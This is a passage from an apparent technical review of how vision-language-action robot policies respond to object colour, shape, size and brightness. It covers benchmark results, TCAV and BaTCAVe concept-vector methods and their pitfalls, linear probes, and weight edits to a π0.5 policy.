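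In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied the target's colour, texture and size separately. They trained five policies on unaltered scenes and tested them on 20 simulated tasks. Adding objects or changing the target's colour or the lighting reduced performance most, and changing the target's size reduced it less. However, the new colour could be any of 20, while the size varied only within narrow limits that depended on the task, such as 25% either way for a basketball and 5% in a hockey task. Larger changes in size might have had a greater effect.

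Two years later, *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared ACT with π0.5 on 28 new tasks, with 200 attempts for each combination of task and change. Changes in appearance lowered success by an average of about 29% for ACT and 8–10% for π0.5, but these included changes to the lighting, table and camera as well as the object's colour and texture. Morgan and colleagues suspect that π0.5 benefits from a much larger vision network and from training on web images. π0.5 was also the weaker policy to begin with, succeeding in only 21% of unaltered one-armed tasks and 13% of two-armed ones.

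Changing the size of the object that the robot handles either left the success rate unchanged or raised it. A larger banana, for instance, is easier to scoop up. A policy could get the size of every object wrong and still score better on this test, so the result is weak evidence of whether either policy responds to size as a visual property.

Morgan and colleagues repeated some of the colour and size changes on a real arm with ACT on five tasks, running 20 trials per condition. Across all the conditions they repeated, simulated success rates explained about half the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). The relative effect of each change matched more closely, differing by 12 percentage points on average.

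### VLA models that return to a remembered place

Most of the recent tests of VLA models build on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which many models succeed more than 90% of the time. Fei and colleagues' extension, LIBERO-Plus, alters seven factors, but none of them is the target object's own colour, shape or size. According to *DIVA* (2026), LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants, and each policy attempts each variant once.

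The table shows two of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested in 2025, and MCF-Proto, a policy from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 66.0% |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | 69.7% |
| Instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 80.1% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 82.1% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
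| Sensor noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 84.0% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 98.3% |

Newer policies have narrowed the gaps. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% across all of LIBERO-Plus for a model that scores 96.8% on the standard tasks. It cautions that the categories differ in difficulty, so a lower score in one category does not show what caused it.

Fei and colleagues separated the two changes that the layout category combines. Adding extra objects did little harm to five of the models, including π0, but moving the target did a lot of harm. When told to fetch the tomato sauce in a scene where it had always fetched the alphabet soup, a model still tended to go for the soup. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised where the target would be.

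Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found more direct signs of this in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing the robot was supposed to pick up, the robot closed its gripper on the empty spot. When they put a can of soup there, it picked up the soup. Moving the target by more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero, while π0.5 tolerated moves of up to about 0.4.

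LIBERO-PRO changes the target's appearance, but it groups colour, texture and size into one category. Policies score fairly high in that category. In *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), one policy succeeded 72% of the time after changes to the object and 18% after changes to its position. For another, VLA-Adapter, the figures were 74% and 0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute such robustness largely to overfitting. The high scores are weak evidence that these policies recognise objects whatever their colour or size because, as the previous section noted, a test of appearance shows little if the target never moves.

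Models differ greatly in how much they need to see the target object. In *VLA-Trace*, replacing the target with background reduced one model's success rate from 95.6% to 13.0%. The rate was 61.6% when the target was blacked out and 74.0% when it was a coarse mosaic. This model evidently needed to see something there, but could often succeed without the object's colour and surface detail. Another model succeeded 94.2% of the time with its target replaced by background, so testing its response to the target's colour in the same scenes would find almost no effect.

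The latest of these benchmarks, *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), still does not isolate shape. It tested 12 VLA models on six groups of tasks. The visual perception group varies the object's category, shape and texture, and adds look-alikes, so a low score there could come from any of these four changes. The models averaged 22.3% over all six groups, and 7.2% on tasks that went beyond the kind they had trained on.

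### How well each attribute has been tested

| Attribute | Best available tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 141 colours on three systems; separate colour changes in two large simulated benchmarks; look-alikes | Strong colours may also be the training colours |
| Texture | Separate changes in the same two benchmarks | Other studies mix it with colour |
| Shape | Mazes; look-alike objects and receptacles | Few objects, not fully counterbalanced |
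| Size | Separate changes in the same two benchmarks | Narrow range; alters the grasp |
| Brightness | Changes to the whole image | Not confined to the object |
| Distance | Moving the camera back | Shrinks everything in view |

The orange-box network in the first section shows that brightness deserves more attention than it has had, and results for whole images suggest that its effects could be large. *RawVLA* (2026) changed the contrast of the camera images for several VLA policies. With a moderate change, Qwen3-OFT's score dropped from 97.8% to 15.7%, while Qwen3-PI's stayed at about 97%, although the two had scored almost the same on unaltered images. These results don't show whether either policy would react to a darker object in an otherwise normal scene.

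The evidence on distance is even weaker. Liu and colleagues moved the camera back in eight steps, and π0 succeeded 44% of the time. Its coefficient of 0.53 is close to the 0.50 expected by chance. Even a clear effect would have been hard to interpret, because moving the camera also changes how positions in the image correspond to positions on the table.

### Why no general ranking survives

The strongest candidate for a general rule is that colour matters more than shape. In the experiments of Chavan and colleagues, this held when the policy picked objects but not when the same policy chose receptacles in the same task. In the mazes, it held against a red line but often failed against a green one. Pumacay and colleagues support the claim that colour matters more than size, but they compared large changes of colour with small changes of size.

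Some broader comparisons have been more consistent. In the LIBERO family of tests, moving the camera, the robot or the target usually hurts performance more than changing the light or the background, and this is still true of policies from 2026. However, these policies were trained on demonstrations in which those positions hardly varied, and Xie and colleagues found that more varied training reduces such losses.

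Ranking attributes fairly requires equally large changes to each, but there is no obvious way to compare turning a cube blue with making it a fifth larger. An engineer with a particular robot can avoid this problem by using the range of colours, shapes and sizes that the robot will encounter at work. The same policy may then have different but equally valid rankings in a kitchen and in a warehouse whose boxes come in two colours and twenty sizes.

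## Concept vectors that measure a policy's response to a named property

Concept vectors can test an attribute without altering the scene, which helps with attributes such as shape that are hard to change cleanly. An engineer needs only pictures that have the property and pictures that lack it. The engineer runs both sets through the network, finds the direction in which its internal activations differ, and calculates how the action target would respond to a small step in that direction. This requires access to the network's activations and gradients, but no simulator or retraining.

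### How TCAV works

The best-known version is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced for image classifiers:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
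3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the concept's side.
4. For each test picture of the class in question, such as zebras, calculate how the class score changes for a tiny step along v.
5. Report the share of test pictures for which the change is positive.

Let a(x) be the layer's activations for picture x, h the part of the network that turns them into the class score, and X the set of test pictures. The sensitivity of one picture and the score for the whole set are

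$$S(x)=\nabla h(a(x))\cdot v,\qquad \mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X: S(x)>0\}|}{|X|}.$$

A score near 1 means that the concept raises the class score in almost every picture, and a score near 0 means that the concept lowers the class score in almost every picture. A score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In a test on zebras, this removed a misleadingly high score for dots in one layer. The concept pictures can come from outside the network's training data, and for one class, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.

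An engineer can also replace the random pictures with pictures of a rival concept, then use the vector to test whether a step from blue toward red, for example, raises the output.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks for which they could estimate how much each relied on the image or the caption. They wrote captions on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to estimate its reliance on the image. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the image, and TCAV gave the image a high score for that class. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image as the share of wrong captions rose, and the image's TCAV score rose too.

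In the example pictures used to make the caption vector, all the pixels outside the caption were shuffled so that no object was recognisable. Shuffling can't isolate an object's attributes in the same way, because a cube in a picture always has some colour.

### How the example pictures shape the vector

Suppose a layer in each of the three invented policies contains just the numbers r (1 for red) and c (1 for a cube). An engineer who wants a vector for "cube" collects pictures of cubes, three-quarters of them red, and comparison pictures of blue balls. A simple way to find the vector is to subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. This gives (0.75, 1), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Policy A moves at a speed of 10r, so its gradient is (10, 0), and

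$$S=(10,0)\cdot(0.6,0.8)=6.$$

The result is positive even though policy A ignores shape. The table compares this vector with (0, 1), which the engineer would have found if red had been equally common in both sets.

| Policy | Gradient at a red cube | Derivative along (0.6, 0.8) | Derivative along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10r | (10, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| B: 10c | (0, 10) | 8 | 10 |
| C: 10rc | (10, 10) | 14 | 10 |

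With the biased vector, "cube" gets a TCAV score of 1.0 on red cubes under all three policies. The classifier's accuracy does not reveal the bias, because the vector perfectly separates the cubes from the balls in the engineer's pictures. The vector would fail on red balls, but the pictures contain none.

The vector also depends on how it is fitted. A classifier that maximizes the gap between the sets would return (0, 1) even from the biased pictures, because they include some blue cubes. If every cube were red, it would return an equal mixture of colour and shape.

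Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) report the same kind of error in trained networks in *Explaining Explainability*. They generated pictures of simple shapes with different colours and textures, and examined how networks recognised striped triangles. Only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers when colour and shape varied independently, but red also scored high when only triangles could be red.

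Nicolson and colleagues consider that score misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 pictures with striped triangles in the test set and so probably did not use red. This argument is weak because, if only triangles are red, a network could use red as good evidence of a triangle without making mistakes. Recolouring the triangles would have settled the question. For the coloured bars of Goyal and colleagues, recolouring showed that the classifier ignored colour, although TCAV gave colour the top score.

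Colours cause another difficulty because they exclude each other. In the networks Nicolson and colleagues studied, the vectors for different colours often pointed partly away from each other, so a step toward red was also a step away from blue. A policy that slows down for blue objects and doesn't respond to red in particular could therefore score high for red.

A concept vector can also encode position. Nicolson and colleagues showed that examples with stripes on the left produce a vector for "stripes on the left" rather than for stripes in general. This is a serious risk for robots because an object's position largely determines how the arm should move. If most of the red example objects are on the left, a policy that ignores colour may seem to move left because an object is red. In a convolutional layer, one can check for this by calculating the vector's length separately for each region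 of the image. Adding mirrored copies of the examples removes left-right bias from the set of images.

The comparison pictures matter as much as the examples. Nicolson and colleagues tested medical concepts on a network that detects skin cancer. With random comparison pictures, the linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. Using pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to 60–75%, but it also made the vectors for opposite properties, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, resemble each other. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked medically sensible with both.

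For a "cube" vector, the cubes and the comparison objects should come in the same colours, sizes and positions. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020) proposes a statistical correction for cases where this is impossible. The correction relies on class labels to remove the confounding, and a robot policy has none, so it would need a substitute for them.

### What a count of signs leaves out

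TCAV counts how often the derivative is positive and ignores its size. If a policy's speed is 9r + c, where r is colour and c is shape, colour has nine times the effect of shape, yet both score 1.0. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a different measure could include size.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that the score also treats a zero derivative like a negative one. When Goyal and colleagues trained their classifier on bars whose colour was unrelated to their direction, TCAV scored colour 0, which they took to mean that colour had no influence. On TCAV's scale, however, no influence is 0.5, and 0 should mean that the colour counts against the class in every picture.

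For a robot policy, a low score can indicate a strong response. If the action target is leftward speed, a score of 0 for red may mean that red shifts the robot's motion to the right every time.

Like a gradient heatmap, TCAV can also miss an attribute whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a policy makes the robot approach an object at full speed whenever the object's redness exceeds half the maximum. At a fully red cube the derivative is zero, so red scores 0, even though painting the cube blue would stop the robot.

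### Extending TCAV to robot actions

Sagar and colleagues adapted TCAV to robots in a method called BaTCAVe, short for Bayesian Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. As the first section described, the user picks out the behaviour of interest with a rule about the outputs, which Sagar and colleagues call an "action concept". For an arm that moves right and down with its gripper open, the rule is

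$$C_A=\left(\frac{dx}{dt}>0\right)\wedge\left(\frac{dz}{dt}<0\right)\wedge(d>0.5),$$

where x and z are the horizontal and vertical positions and d is the gripper's opening. A rule that is either true or false has no useful derivative, so in practice it selects the actions to analyse. The user still has to choose a number to differentiate, and the method's formulas do not specify one for a rule that combines several outputs.

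The other change concerns the concept vector. Many different boundaries may separate the two sets of examples, so Sagar and colleagues estimate a probability distribution over vectors instead of choosing one. If X⁺ and X⁻ are the examples with and without the concept, and z holds their labels, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(v\mid z,X^+,X^-)\propto p(z\mid v,X^+,X^-)\,p(v).$$

The prior p(v) is a normal distribution. The exact answer has no convenient formula, so they use an approximation, q(v), and draw R vectors from it. The mean score is the share of positive derivatives over all the vectors and test inputs:

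$$\bar s=\frac{1}{R\,|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\partial f^{C_A}(x)}{\partial a(x)}\cdot v_r>0\right].$$

Here f with the superscript C_A is the policy's output for the chosen behaviour, and the symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. BaTCAVe reports the mean with a standard deviation and uses this spread, along with the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples, to judge the explanation:

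- **Off-base:** the accuracy is low. The network's activations do not separate the concept from its opposite, so nobody should trust the score.
- **Imprecise:** the accuracy is high, but so is the spread. Several explanations are possible.
- **Precise:** the accuracy is high and the spread is low. Sagar and colleagues call these explanations "highly trustworthy".

They leave the thresholds to the user, who might be lenient when debugging an assembly line and strict when approving a self-driving car.

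A confounded vector can look precise. Suppose every cube in the example pictures is red and every comparison ball is blue. A classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, but there is no way to tell from the pictures whether colour or shape makes the difference. With enough pictures, nearly every "cube" vector drawn from the distribution would point partly toward red and give policy A a positive derivative. The policy would then get a score close to 1, with a spread close to 0, for an attribute it ignores. The accuracy and the spread measure how well the pictures determine the vector, not whether the vector represents the named property.

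### A robot that responded to darkness

Sagar and colleagues first tried BaTCAVe on a JetBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot used AlexNet, a network already trained to classify photographs, with a new last layer that chose between "obstacle" and "free". They fine-tuned the whole network on 175 pictures of each class until it classified every validation picture correctly. The obstacle in the training pictures was always the same orange box.

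They then asked 20 engineering students, each with at least a year's experience training networks, what the network had learned. The students saw the training pictures and a description of the network, but were not told that the goal was to avoid orange obstacles. They first answered in their own words and then chose from a list of possible concepts. Many expected the network to separate orange from everything else.

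From the BaTCAVe results, Sagar and colleagues instead concluded that the network had learned to tell dark objects from light ones and treated the orange box as dark. To check this, they gradually changed the box's brightness and observed how the network's confidence changed.

The brightness check is the strongest evidence in the experiment because it doesn't depend on concept vectors. It shows that brightness affected the decision, but orange may also have had an effect, since a darker orange box is still orange and Sagar and colleagues report no test that changed only the hue.

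The concept scores are a poor basis for comparing the two attributes. The "dark" vector contrasts dark pictures with light ones, while the "orange" vector contrasts orange pictures with random static, in which each pixel has its own random colour. The "orange" vector may therefore largely encode smoothness. A fairer test would compare orange with another colour of the same brightness.

The result also depended on how the network was trained. When Sagar and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer, orange became more prominent relative to dark, which was closer to what they had intended. The score for dark also stayed about the same whether or not they rotated the training pictures or varied their colours, whereas it changed with full fine-tuning. They suggest that engineers could use such comparisons to choose a training method.

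Other networks, trained on a variety of obstacles, did not distinguish the dark examples from the light ones, whether fine-tuning covered all the layers or only the last. The reliance on darkness therefore probably came from training with a single box.

Sagar and colleagues also tested distance, using examples at 30, 45 and 60 units from the obstacle. The score rose with distance, and they took this as confirmation that the network had learned distance. But they compared each set with random static, so each vector mixes distance with everything else that separates a photograph from static. A vector from the pictures at 30 units to those at 60 would isolate distance better, though it would still include the obstacle's size in the image.

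### Joint positions and spoken-style commands

In the second experiment, a simulated arm lifted a cube, moved a can and fitted a nut onto a peg. The policy received lists of numbers describing the object, the position and orientation of the arm's end, and the gripper, rather than images. To represent a concept such as "object", Sagar and colleagues kept the actual values for the object and filled the rest of the list with random values. The comparison examples were entirely random. A high score shows that realistic values for one group of inputs raise the output, but it can't be attributed to a specific property such as size.

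When the arm lifted the cube, the object scored 0.98 and the position of the arm's end scored 0.99, while the end's orientation scored 0.42 and the gripper 0.39. This makes sense because the task is to grasp a cube and raise it.

The spreads tell us little that the means do not. If a quantity can only be 0 or 1 and has a mean of m, its standard deviation has to be

$$\sqrt{m(1-m)}.$$

For a mean of 0.42 this gives 0.49, exactly the reported spread. The table makes the same comparison for other results.

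| Task and movement | Group of inputs | Mean score | Reported spread | Spread of a yes-or-no variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift cube, up | Orientation | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Lift cube, up | Gripper | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Pick and place, up | Arm position | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Pick and place, up | Gripper | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Nut assembly, sideways | Object | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Lift cube, up | Object | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

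Most of the spreads are thus close to the largest value that their means allow. A score near 0.5 will nearly always look imprecise, and a score near 0 or 1 will look precise. (One entry in the full results, 0.28 ± 0.73, must be an error, since numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5.)

The pattern may arise because Sagar and colleagues applied the method at the last layer of this policy, which is linear. The derivative of a linear function is the same for every input, so each sampled vector gives a positive sign for either all the test inputs or none of them. The score then depends only on the vectors, and testing more arm movements adds no information about the policy. Applying the method at an earlier layer would avoid this problem.

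The third experiment used a similar arm with a camera and written commands. The image concepts were the cube, the gripper and the table, each shown with the rest of the picture blurred. Their scores were too uncertain to support a conclusion. The language test compared ten proper commands, such as "Lift the box", with ten verbs alone and ten strings of gibberish. The verbs scored highest at the moment of lifting, so Sagar and colleagues concluded that the verb mattered more than the rest of the sentence. However, every proper command ended in "the box", and no set contained the noun alone, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the policy used the name of the object.

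### A score of zero in the driving experiment

In the last experiment, Sagar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy to drive a simulated car from camera images. They asked which colours explained steering above a certain angle, and concluded that the car relied more on black, the colour of the road, than on orange, the colour of the traffic cones.

Black scored higher than orange but only slightly higher than green, with black-to-green ratios of 1.05 and 1.03 in two comparisons. Random pictures scored 1.93 times as high as cones. Sagar and colleagues warn that distant cones cover too few pixels to give a clear signal, so the low score for cones may reflect their size in the image.

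They also tracked the score for black over time. At about step 35 the car pointed off the road, and the score rose as the car steered back. They took this as a sign that the policy had recovered by focusing on the road. But steering back also brings more of the road into view, which could by itself explain the rise.

To find out which part of the network caused the poor driving, they compared the concept's score in two layers. It was 0 in the last convolutional layer, which processes the image, and 0.822 in the last of the layers that turn the result into an action. They concluded that the errors did not originate in the convolutional layers and that the policy needed more training rather than a better image encoder.

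A score of 0 does not support that conclusion. It could mean that black pushed the steering the other way in every test picture, which would be a strong and consistent response. It could also mean that all the derivatives were exactly zero. The derivative at the convolutional layer also depends on every layer between it and the steering output, so a faulty final layer could reverse the sign even if the encoder were perfect.

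A better test would be to train a simple classifier to predict the road's position from the encoder's activations. If it succeeds, the encoder preserves that information, and the fault is more likely to be in the later layers. If it fails, training the later layers further is unlikely to help.

### When layers and repeated runs disagree

TCAV results often differ between layers, even when the network works well. In one test, Nicolson and colleagues found that the concept "cross" seemed to count in favour of a class in one layer and against it in the next, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both. They suggest that vectors in different layers represent different aspects of a concept.

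Agreement between layers is scored from 0, when they split evenly between positive and negative influence, to 1, when they all agree. The average was 0.84 for the generated pictures and 0.87 for a network trained on photographs, but 23% and 14% of the results, respectively, scored 0.5 or less. The paper recommends testing several layers, which in the driving experiment would have shown whether the zero was an isolated result.

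As a remedy, *GCAV* (2025) builds one global vector for a concept across the layers. It also shows that deliberately altering the example pictures can easily change a result. In one layer, this raised the score of "dotted" for zebras from 0.52 to 0.96. Averaged over the layers, it raised the standard score by 62% and the global version by 43%, so the global vector was less affected but still vulnerable.

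Results also vary between runs because each run uses different random comparison pictures. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the variance of the vector falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. In the paper's experiments, however, the TCAV score often stopped stabilizing as N grew. For some test pictures the true derivative is about zero, so even a tiny change in the vector can flip the derivative's sign.

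Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise splitting the random pictures into several groups, calculating a score with each, and averaging the scores. For a stable vector, they advise using as many pictures as possible in a single run and taking the difference between the averages. *FastCAV* (2025), which uses a closely related calculation, produced TCAV results consistent with those from a trained classifier.

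Schnoor and colleagues disagree about splitting the pictures. They would use all of them for one vector and replace the sharp switch at zero with a gradual one. If Sᵢ is the derivative for test picture i and τᵢ is its standard error due to uncertainty in the vector, the new score for m pictures is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A derivative of 0 now counts as 0.5 instead of 0. A derivative of 6 with a standard error of 3 counts as 0.98, which is the probability that the true value is positive. Another setting of the same formula gives the same average result as splitting the pictures into groups, with no more variance, provided that the vectors follow a normal distribution.

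BaTCAVe's mean score has almost the same form. If the distribution over vectors is normal, the share of sampled vectors with a positive derivative approaches Φ(Sᵢ/τᵢ) as the number of samples grows. The mean therefore already includes the uncertainty about the vector, which is another reason the separate spread adds so little. One could show how much the score varies between vectors by calculating a complete score for each sampled vector and plotting all the scores.

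None of these corrections protects against confounded examples, and adding more examples with the same bias only makes the wrong answer look more certain. In the false result for policy A, the derivative along the "cube" vector was 6. If the standard error is 3, four times as many pictures with the same bias would halve the standard error to 1.5 and raise the corrected score from 0.98 to more than 0.999.

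### Concept directions in newer robot policies

Later work on robots has moved from scoring concepts toward finding them automatically and using them to change behaviour. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) prompts a model with an image and an instruction to list the factors that matter for a task, which can include objects, surfaces and safety-critical attributes. Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that BaTCAVe can only assess the concepts somebody thinks to test. For example, the students who expected orange to matter might never have tested darkness. Generating the list automatically would help with this limitation.

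*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) compares a policy's activations in successful and failed runs, then adjusts the activations while the robot works. This raised average success by 20% in simulation and 40% on real robots. The information that separated success from failure occupied a few directions in activation space. If the same is true of colour or shape, a single concept vector will capture only part of how the policy represents that property.

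Instead of calculating a derivative, an engineer could test a concept vector for "red" more strictly by removing that direction from the activations during a run and seeing whether the robot still goes to the red cube. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), removing internal features that matched concepts left the success rate of π0.5 at 93% on one set of tasks, while removing features linked to its movements lowered it by 14 percentage points.

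## Finding attributes inside vision-language-action models

Researchers also look for attributes in a VLA model's activations. Probes read out a labelled property, while sparse autoencoders find recurring patterns without labels. Either method can show that a model encodes an attribute, but to find out whether the model uses it, researchers must change the activations and measure the effect on the action. So far, they have mostly changed features related to the arm's movement, the phase of the task or which object to fetch, rather than an object's colour, shape or size.

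### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a network's activations. To make one for colour:

1. Run the policy on scenes with red objects and scenes with blue ones, and record the activations h of one layer.
2. Fit a vector w and a number b so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) is close to 1 for red and close to 0 for blue.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on new scenes.

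The policy's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. High accuracy shows that a simple rule can recover the label from the probed layer in scenes like those tested. That accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because if 80% of the objects are red, a probe that always predicts "red" is right 80% of the time. If every red object was a cube, a "colour" probe may instead detect shape, a problem that also affects concept vectors.

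Even a perfect probe shows only that the layer encodes the attribute, not that the policy uses it. For example, if a layer of the hypothetical policy B contains the values (r, c), where r represents colour and c represents shape, a probe with weights w = (1, 0) reads the colour without error, even though B's speed is 10c and so depends only on shape.

Trained VLA models can also encode an instruction without relying on it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, linear probes could easily decode the instruction from the models' activations. But when the researchers gave one model, OpenVLA-OFT, an empty instruction, its success rate fell only from 99.2% to 96.0% on tasks that varied the objects. It fell from 98.8% to 12.0% on tasks that varied the goal. The model relied on the instruction mainly when the scene did not make the goal obvious.

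Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, probed OpenVLA for object properties, relations between objects, and the state of the robot's action. The probes were more than 90% accurate in most layers. Information about objects did not appear in earlier layers than information about actions, contrary to what they had expected.

Lu and colleagues took their tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, where the instruction says where the bowl is. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* that all ten of these tasks share one base scene. A probe for "the bowl is on the stove" could therefore succeed by recognising the task or the wording of the instruction, even if the model hasn't worked out the relation from the image. Lu and colleagues wanted a separate reasoning system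 to monitor the robot, which only requires that the probe can read the state.

Researchers can also use a probe's direction to change the network. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, studies which action-relevant features a linear rule can separate in several VLA designs. Buurmeijer's group also built a controller on these readouts that changed how π0.5 grasped and which object it chose, according to *Not All Features Are Created Equal*.

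### A yellow block and a Rubik's cube

In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) studied a π0.5 policy on a simulated task it had not been trained on, stacking a yellow block on a red one. The policy succeeded in 28 of 64 practice episodes. In 48 of 63 episodes, the arm first went for a nearby Rubik's cube with a yellow face.

π0.5 consists of a vision-language model, which processes the images and the instruction, and an action expert, a second network that draws on the first to generate the movement. Abbas and Seraj report how well the activations in each part separate the block from the cube, using a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). Its standard definition, for activations projected onto a line, is

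$$d'=\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}},$$

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages for the two objects and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations. A d′ of 3 means that the averages lie three standard deviations apart. If both sets of values follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best cut-off between them classifies a share Φ(d′/2) correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table applies this formula.

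| Activations | d′ | Correct with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | about 10–20 | more than 99.9999% |
| Action expert | about 2–3 | 84–93% |
| Expected by chance | about 1.7 | 80% |

The chance level of 1.7 may come from how d′ was measured. Two identical groups should have a d′ of 0, but searching many dimensions for the direction that best separates two samples will find an accidental difference. With n examples of each object and p numbers in the layer, pure noise gives a d′ of roughly √(2p/n) if the same examples are used to set the direction and measure the separation. The layers of π0.5's action expert contain 1,024 numbers, so 700 examples of each object would give 1.7. This is only one possible explanation, because Abbas and Seraj do not explain how they calculated d′ or its chance level. Whatever the cause, a d′ of 2 in the action expert could be almost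 entirely noise.

They conclude that the action expert "barely uses the distinction". However, d′ measures what a layer encodes, not what it uses. The network can ignore a large difference in activations or use a small one to control a movement. The high d′ values in the vision-language model also don't show which attribute separates the objects, because a plain block and a Rubik's cube differ in colour and pattern, and possibly in size and position.

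### Edits that tried to strengthen the signal

If the action expert fails because it receives too little information distinguishing the objects, strengthening that information should help. The language model Claude Opus wrote three edits to the policy's weights to do this. One increased attention along the direction that separates the objects, another amplified the information the vision-language model passes on, and the last combined that amplification with a rewired attention head. The edits changed between 12 million and 30.4 million values.

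Each edited policy succeeded in 21 of 64 episodes, compared with 28 for the unedited one. This drop of 11 percentage points could be due to chance, since the interval for the difference runs from about −27 to +5 points. When Abbas and Seraj reran one of the edited policies on the same 64 starting scenes, it again succeeded 21 times, but only 46 episodes had the same outcome as before. The results make a large improvement unlikely but do not show that the edits lowered the success rate. The edits also suppressed a useful behavior, backing away from the cube after touching it.

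Other attempts did no better. Four smaller edits by GPT-6 Astra had effects no larger than the noise. Another Claude editor added a direction to the last layer of the action expert and raised success from 12 to 16 of 32 episodes. But when the editor checked the first movements, they had not shifted toward the yellow block by more than the usual variation between runs, so the edit had not worked as intended.

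These failures leave the diagnosis without causal support. The direction that best separates the two objects may not be one that the action expert uses. But the failures do not refute the diagnosis, because an edit can strengthen the right signal and still break something else.

The arm may also go for the cube for some reason other than the colour yellow. It did not change course when an editor changed the instruction, even to name a green block. A policy that ignores the colour word in this scene may be responding to the cube's pattern, size or position on the table. Abbas and Seraj report no test in which they repainted the cube's yellow face or swapped the positions of the two objects. Either test would give better evidence than d′ about whether yellow drives the arm's action.

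The confusion also explains only part of the poor performance. In one set of 32 episodes, the policy succeeded in 3 of the 13 where it first grasped the Rubik's cube, and in 9 of the 17 where it first grasped the yellow block. If the confusion disappeared and nothing else changed, the expected success rate would be about half.

### Copying a state that works

An edit to the same policy did work on a different task. When told to put "the cube then the banana in the bowl", the policy grasped the cube but usually dropped it before reaching the bowl. With the wording "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", it succeeded in 22 of 32 episodes, compared with 3 with the original wording.

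Abbas and Seraj replayed 21 recorded moments at which the policy was about to let go too early. They first pushed the image activations along a cube-versus-banana direction that tracked the change in wording. In two attempts, this prevented none of the 21 releases. They then copied the whole effect of the better wording into the weights at selected positions. For each layer, the rows of K hold the average inputs under the original wording, and the rows of V hold the changes that the better wording produced. The edit to the weights is

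$$\Delta W=K^{\top}(KK^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}V,$$

where λ keeps the edit small. This is roughly the smallest change that makes the layer respond to the old wording as it did to the new one. It prevented all 21 releases and raised success on new starting scenes from 27 to 106 of 128. An equally large edit in random directions left success unchanged.

The cube-versus-banana direction thus encoded the wording but did not control the action. The successful edit copied a state in which the policy was known to act correctly, so it did not require knowing which direction mattered.

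No rewording produced such a state for the yellow block, but changing the scene might. An engineer could paint over the cube's yellow face and replay the same moment. If the arm then turned to the block, the difference between the activations with and without the paint would contain the effect of that face. Adding this difference to the activations from the original scene, one layer at a time, would show where in the network it changes the action.

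### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe can only find properties that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder instead rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and a person works out afterwards what the features represent:

1. Record a layer's activations h during many runs.
2. Train an encoder that turns h into a list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds h from z.
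3. Pick a feature and collect the moments when its value is highest.
4. Label the feature with what those moments have in common, and write down how changing it should affect the robot.
5. Change the feature while the policy runs. This is called steering.
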